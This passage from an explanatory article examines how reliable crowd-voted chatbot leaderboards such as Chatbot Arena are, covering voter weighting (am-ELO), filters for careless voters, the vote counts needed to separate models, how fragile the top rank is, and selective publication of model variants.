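They first used AUC to check whether the weights improved predictions of votes. AUC is the probability that a method predicts a higher chance of winning for a randomly chosen win than for a randomly chosen loss. Random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.750 with equal weights and 0.758 with am-ELO, each with a stated uncertainty of about 0.007. The paper calls the improvement significant, but it is small.

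The other test corrupted the votes of some of the 42 people, always fewer than half. These voters reversed every win, called everything a tie, changed each win to either a tie or a win for the other model, or did a mixture of the three. Nearly all of them received a θ below zero. The method's F1 score, which falls if it misses bad voters or flags good ones, reached 90% with a θ cutoff of zero and 95% with a cutoff of 0.005, about a fifth of the average θ. am-ELO also reduced the inconsistency in the order of the models to about 30% of its level under ordinary scoring, except when the voters called everything a tie, which hardly affects a ranking.

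These simulated voters were easier to catch than real careless ones. The third kind of corruption, which the paper calls "random", changes every win, whereas real random clicking would leave about half of them unchanged. A voter who reverses or ties every choice tends to vote against the ranking and gets a negative θ. A voter who clicks at random has a true θ of zero, so the estimate could be positive or negative.

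How far the estimate strays depends on the number of votes and on how different the models are. If an average voter has a θ of 1, a rough formula for the standard error of a random voter's θ is

```
standard error = 2 / (g × √n)
```

where n is the number of votes and g is the typical gap between the models, in units of 174 Elo points. With 50 votes and a typical gap of 174 points, the standard error is about 0.28, so the method can usually distinguish a random voter from an average one. With a typical gap of 35 points, about the distance between first and fifteenth place in November 2026, the standard error rises to 1.4. Fifty votes would then reveal almost nothing about the voter, and it would take about 1,250 to restore the original precision.

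The 50-vote minimum excluded 87% of the votes in the early dataset, which would make the margins of error on the scores nearly three times as wide. Liu and colleagues intend to let people back in once they have voted enough, but most visitors never will. A more practical version might give newcomers an average weight and adjust it only as evidence accumulates. That would keep their votes but do little about careless people who vote once or twice.

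### Checking how people voted

A site doesn't need a long record if it looks at how people behave instead of which answers they choose. *RSI Arena* did this with its reading-time rule, and it also excluded votes by its organizers. After checks and cleaning, 1,291 of the 1,685 first-round votes remained. Of these, 1,003 were decisive, 159 were ties and 129 were "both are bad".

The organizers also mixed in battles with one off-topic answer, and voters chose correctly in 100 of 102. Such attention checks work even for someone who votes only a few times, because they have a right answer that doesn't depend on taste. But 102 checks spread over many visitors are too few to judge any one visitor, and are more useful for estimating how attentive the whole group was.

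A reading-time rule could also affect the ranking because it is stricter for long answers. In the first round, models' typical answers ranged from 61 to 523 tokens (word fragments). At an ordinary reading speed, two answers at the lower end take about 20 seconds to read, and two at the upper end take about three minutes. Many people would stop reading a long answer once they found a serious mistake in it. If the rule discards their votes, some of the wordy model's losses are not counted.

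Time on the page also doesn't show whether a voter read the answers. Even after the checks, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. Some voters may have waited without reading and picked the answer that looked more thorough, while others who spent as long may have read every word and preferred the extra detail.

Still, these checks have an important advantage over the tests based on votes. They never ask whether a voter agreed with other people.

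### When an unusual voter is sincere

The main objection to filtering by agreement is that it removes people with uncommon tastes along with people who vote badly. Careful raters often disagree about open-ended questions, so Zhao and colleagues argue that low agreement on such questions can't show which voters are careless.

A user who always picks the answer that one in five voters picked might be a manipulator, or might prefer short answers on a site where most people like long ones. Both kinds of user would produce the same M after 15 votes.

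Suppose 80 of 100 voters prefer a wordy model and 20 prefer a concise one. The concise model then trails by 241 Elo points. If a filter removes half of the minority, the concise model's share falls to 10 of 90 votes, or 11%, and the gap grows to 361 points. Agreement among the remaining votes also rises, which makes the data look cleaner even though the filter has removed only honest opinions. With am-ELO, a voter whose tastes ran against the whole ranking could get a negative weight, and their votes for the concise model would then count against it.

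Liu and colleagues acknowledge that θ mainly measures how well a voter separates strong models from weak ones and how closely they agree with other voters. Their proposal that sites reward people in proportion to θ would make this worse, since the easiest way to earn the reward would be to guess what most people like.

The objection is stronger against a sensitive filter than against the test LMSYS published, which rarely flags anyone and wrongly flagged one normal user out of 25 in its trial. It is also weaker for questions with a right answer, where someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone is probably making mistakes.

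Zhao and colleagues suggest judging voters by the overall ranking of models that their votes imply. Someone who likes short answers will disagree with the crowd about many individual battles but may still tend to choose the stronger of two models. In am-ELO, this person would keep a positive weight θ, because θ depends on how their votes line up with the models' scores, not on whether each vote matches the majority.

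This protects people with scattered disagreements better than people with a consistent minority taste. A lawyer who needs precise citations, for example, might have good reasons to rank the models quite differently from the public. It could also miss a patient attacker who votes honestly except when one favored model appears, because the attacker's ranking would be nearly normal, with only that model out of place.

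The other approach is to ask voters for their reasons. Zhao and colleagues expect this to make careless visitors think harder or leave the vote blank, and to let the site filter on the reasons as well as the verdict. A note that an answer was "too long" would show that the vote reflected a sincere preference, even though a test based on agreement might discard it.

But writing reasons takes effort, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how a site could collect them without discouraging voters. A convincing reason also isn't strong evidence of a careful vote. In Wu's experiment with secretly swapped answers, many participants readily praised an answer they had just rejected. Someone using a program to cast false votes could also have a chatbot write the reasons.

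Arena could publish scores with and without its filter for unusual voters, which would measure how much the filter harms the representation of minority tastes without requiring Arena to decide which voters are sincere. If the filter mostly removes random votes, it should widen the gaps between models and leave their order about the same. If models with a distinctive style consistently fall relative to others when the filter is applied, it is probably removing the people who like them.

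## How far the ranking can be trusted given noisy votes

Some careless and dishonest votes get past any filter, and sincere voters often disagree with each other. A ranking can still be stable, because it depends on averages over thousands of votes. If the public splits 60 to 40 on every battle between two models, two voters agree only 52% of the time. Even then, 1,000 votes are enough to estimate the better-liked model's win rate to within about 3 points, which leaves little doubt that most people prefer it.

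This works only for errors that favor neither model, not for a shared taste for long answers or a campaign for one company.

### Votes needed to separate two models

If two models are d Elo points apart and d is small, the better one's win rate is about 0.144 × d percentage points above 50%. The 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is 98 points divided by the square root of the number of decisive votes. The lead equals its margin of error when the number of votes is about

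```
n = 464,000 / d²
```

so halving the gap quadruples the votes needed. At that number, chance still hides the lead half the time. The last column of the table gives the votes needed for an 80% chance of a clear result.

| Gap | Better model's win rate | Votes until lead equals margin | Votes for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 points | 54.9% | 400 | 800 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
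| 7 points | 51.0% | 9,500 | 19,300 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 18,500 | 37,900 |

These figures are for decisive votes in direct battles between the two models. Most of a model's votes come from battles with other opponents, and with those votes each of the two models needs about twice as many, or 37,000 each for a 5-point gap. If 10% of the votes are random, all these numbers rise by about 23%.

On Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, the first and fifteenth models were 34 points apart, a gap that a few hundred head-to-head votes can detect. But adjacent models in the top fifteen were only 2.4 points apart on average, and detecting a gap that small takes nearly 80,000 votes.

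### Raters who disagreed and a ranking that held

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between raters and the stability of the resulting ranking. In the study, 105 computer science researchers compared research proposals written by 14 language models and 5 AI research agents, each agent in two versions. Both proposals in each comparison drew on the same list of paper titles and abstracts, and the researchers didn't know which system had written which. They cast more than 6,000 votes, choosing between A, B, "tie" and "both bad".

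When two or more researchers judged the same battle, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was higher, at 0.61, which is possible only because it counts a tie and a win as partial agreement. Opposite verdicts were therefore probably much rarer than the 43.2% disagreement rate suggests.

The team then dropped a random half of the raters, recomputed the ranking and repeated this 200 times. The average Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.980. Leaving out one subject area at a time gave a correlation of 0.998.

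The 0.980 correlation is somewhat inflated because each smaller ranking used votes that were also in the full one. If r is the correlation between a ranking from half the votes and the full ranking, rankings from two separate halves should have a correlation of about 2r² − 1, which is 0.92 here. That is still high, given that the raters disagreed on more than two in five verdicts.

Large differences between the systems help explain why the ranking was stable despite disagreement. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1099.5 by itself and 1276.5 inside an agent called AI-Researcher. About 35 direct votes would usually be enough to detect that 177-point gap. The result is good evidence that disagreement doesn't prevent a stable ranking, but it provides little evidence of how reliably votes can rank models 5 points apart.

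### Why a correlation of 0.98 says little about the top

Arena reported a similar figure in July 2026 for AutoEval, which scores new models before enough people have voted on them. AutoEval generates the new model's answers to prompts from real battles. A reward model, an AI system trained on millions of past votes, then predicts which answers people will prefer. AutoEval combines these predictions with human votes on other models to produce a ranking in less than an hour.

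Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. Its scores had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. This is further evidence that the votes are not mostly random, but it doesn't show that they are correct, since voters' shared habits are predictable too.

Nor does it show that AutoEval can identify the best model. The Spearman correlation depends on how many places each model moves:

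```
correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared moves) / (n³ − n)
```

With 40 models, reversing the order of the top eight would still leave a correlation of 0.984 with the original ranking. The other 32 models keep the correlation high, even though every position a buyer or bettor is likely to care about, except perhaps those in the middle of the eight, would be wrong.

Arena reports that AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. Arena describes models within 5 points of each other as "statistically indistinguishable" in live votes, so those votes provide no reliable order for a predictor to match.

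The platform's developers had used the same argument against MT-Bench. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (LMSYS, 2024) reported a Spearman correlation of 91.3% between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena across 20 models. LMSYS then scored benchmarks only on pairs of models that Chatbot Arena could separate with confidence. A benchmark gained a point for confidently ranking a pair in the same order, lost a point for confidently ranking it in the opposite order, and got zero if it couldn't separate the pair. MT-Bench averaged 26.1%, compared with 89.1% for Arena-Hard, the benchmark LMSYS was introducing. The same caution applies to the 0.88 correlation between visitors' and experts' scores on VisionArena.

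### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied vote manipulation.) Trying every set is impossible, because there are more than 10^194 ways to choose even 57 votes out of 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*.

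Their method starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and takes the pair of models with the smallest gap across the boundary of interest, such as first and second place. It then estimates how much each vote contributes to that gap. For one model's score, ignoring small changes in its opponents' scores, the effect of dropping a vote is about

```
change in Elo points = 174 × (predicted chance of winning − result) / I
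```

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and I is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the model's battles, with p its predicted chance of winning each one. Dropping a loss to a much weaker opponent therefore helps a model most. If a model has 5,000 battles with an average p × (1 − p) of 0.2, dropping a loss it had only a 5% chance of suffering raises its score by about 0.17 points.

The method drops the most influential votes and refits the scores. Because the refit is exact, every reported change in the ranking is real. But the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking, because some votes have a large effect only when dropped together.

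In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview. The paper that reports this is inconsistent about which model was originally first, but it must have been GPT-4-1106-preview, because both removed votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview and removing a model's losses can only help it. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one changed which were in the top ten.

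In one of the two battles, a visitor asked how to make Python classes installable with pip and preferred Vicuna-13B's unfinished answer to GPT-4's. In the other, a student wanted C++ projects for a CV and preferred a list from a small model, StripedHyena, that had little to do with C++. GPT-5.1 judged GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the visitors may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

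The method searches for unexpected results that hurt one particular model, so it makes sense that these votes look like mistakes. GPT-4-1106-preview presumably had some odd losses too. Removing mistakes on one side only can reveal a fragile lead, but it doesn't correct the ranking.

The table gives the results for other data. The last column uses Chatbot Arena's older rank rule, which lets several models share first place. In that column, a change means that any model joined or left the group in first place.

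| Votes | Total | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, visitors | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

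MT-Bench was by far the most robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is because of its expert raters and carefully designed questions. The raters can't be the whole explanation, because the MT-Bench ranking based on AI verdicts was also more robust than any arena's, at 40 of 2,400 (1.67%). MT-Bench also had only six models, most of them far apart in quality.

The researchers ran the same check on sports results, where no voter can make a mistake. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games (0.02%) changed the top team, about the same share as for Chatbot Arena's AI judges. A fragile first place can therefore mean that the two leaders are very close, and is not evidence of bad votes. When the researchers left out all battles involving the second-placed chatbot, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of two.

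### Worst-case removal and sampling error

A confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance from one sample of votes to another, while worst-case removal measures how far someone could move the result by choosing which votes to leave out.

More votes make it clearer which model people prefer, but they don't change the share of votes that must be removed to erase a given percentage lead. Suppose an arena has only two models, and A beats B by 51% to 49%. Removing 2% of the votes, all of them wins for A, produces a draw, whether that is 20 votes out of 1,000 or 20,000 out of a million. With 1,000 votes, A's lead is well within the margin of error, while with a million it is about 20 standard errors.

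Huang, Shen and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes, 100 times for each dataset. Chatbot Arena's top model stayed first in 77 of those trials, and the top model in every other dataset stayed first in all 100. So the arenas' rankings are much more robust to losing random votes than to losing deliberately chosen ones.

The leader stayed first in 77% of trials, which also gives a rough estimate of its lead in Chatbot Arena. Removing 1% of votes at random typically changes the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. For the leader to lose first place in the other 23% of trials, its lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors, while the usual significance test requires 1.96. A new set of 57,477 votes would have been nearly as likely to put the other model first.

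A lead this small should count as a tie. The intervals of the two GPT-4 previews must have overlapped almost completely, so the models would normally have shared a rank under the rule Chatbot Arena used at the time. The two-vote result is a good reason to ignore the order of two tied models, but it doesn't show that the intervals failed.

Huang, Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply and repeated the check on ranks computed from intervals. Removing 29 Chatbot Arena votes still added another model to the group in first place. In WebDev Arena, removing 160 votes ended one model's sole hold on first place. Under any rule with a cutoff, a small change can move a model that is close to the cutoff across it, but the number of votes needed still matters, and 29 is small.

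Another reason not to rely on the intervals alone is that they assume votes are independent draws from the population of interest. In fact, a small group of people casts many of the votes, and similar people may ask similar questions. Worst-case removal doesn't need that assumption, so a buyer can use it to see whether a handful of odd votes decides the order, even if the stated interval is too narrow.

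Arena now gives every model its own rank, so a reader who ignores the rank spread will see a winner even when the lead is as small as the one between the GPT-4 previews.

### The best of 27 equally good models

Noise also gives an advantage to anyone who can try several times and publish the best result. If a company enters several equally good variants of a model, one will come out on top by luck, and its score will be too high on average. The excess is 0.56 standard errors for the best of two, 1.54 for the best of ten and about 2.0 for the best of 27. For variants that win about half their battles, the excess in Elo points is as follows:

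| Variants tested | Excess with 1,000 decisive votes each | Excess with 3,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought this problem to wide attention. Some of its researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. The team tracked unreleased models on the site from January to March 2025 and linked 27 to Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic labs. A company could keep the scores of unsuccessful variants private and release only the best one.

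"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test in which the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, was entered twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the copies' confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that can publish the 1069 and withdraw the 1052 still gains 17 points over its other result without improving the model.

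A second test used two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This gap is about twice its standard error, so Arena's voters may really have preferred the higher-scoring version.

The main dispute is about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20, although its summary of findings gives about 100 points from testing ten. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. In Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each produced a false gain of about 11 points. The table's figure of 14 points is close to this, and it would fall to about 11 if about a third of the votes were counted as ties, at half a win each.

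Both sides have a point, because selection among variants produces a real gain as well as a false one. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of t and the measurement error is s, the best of 27 has, on average,

```
real gain  = 2 × t² / √(t² + s²)
false gain = 2 × s² / √(t² + s²)
```

With t = 10 and s = 6, the winning variant is really about 17 points better than the average variant, and its score is 6 points too high. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, Arena argues that only the 6 points are an error, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That seems right about measurement, but it doesn't address the complaint about fairness, because a lab that tests one version gets neither gain, and the 17-point gain is in pleasing Arena's voters, which may not carry over to other uses.

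Fresh votes remove the false gain, because a lucky variant is no luckier than any other from then on. If the early votes stay in the fit, the remaining excess is

```
excess now = original excess × early votes / (early votes + fresh votes)
```

A variant that starts 22 points too high after 1,000 votes is still 11 points too high after another 1,000, and about 2 points too high after another 9,000. Arena replied that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would call the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. LMArena (2025) then adopted a broader rule in September, under which the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, with no number given. The policy also lets all developers test several variants, subject to the site's capacity.

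*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every tested variant's score and limiting how many variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Readers could then see how many variants a developer tried and adjust for luck, though publishing the scores wouldn't lower the winning variant's score.

### Reliable order, less reliable odds

A ranking can have nearly the right order and still give the wrong odds for a particular pair. This happens with related models, where voters favor the stronger model more often than the scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues found that, on votes held back from the fit, the predicted odds between related models were about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale. For example, a predicted win rate of 70% should be nearly 72%. The error can be much larger for a single pair. The scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance against yi-large,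 but it won 65% of their 229 decisive battles.

Correcting for the misjudged pairs of related models hardly changed the ranking of 129 models in the log from 2023 and 2024. The rank correlation between the corrected and original scores was 0.9999. That alone would be weak evidence about the top of the ranking, but no model's score moved by more than 8 points and no pair of related models swapped places. The misjudged pairs had little influence on the scores because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

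The result was less reassuring in a smaller release of votes from 2025. A correction based on how similarly two models write changed some scores by up to 21 points, mostly for models whose answers were unlike the others'. A change of that size could move a model many places among the leaders of November 2026.

Developers usually want to know whether a new version beats the old one, which is the kind of comparison the formula gets wrong. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between the two versions gave a win rate that was typically within 3 percentage points of the truth. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, however many the site collected. The error from direct votes keeps shrinking as more come in, but confirming a 20-point improvement in rating would still take at least 1,200 of them.
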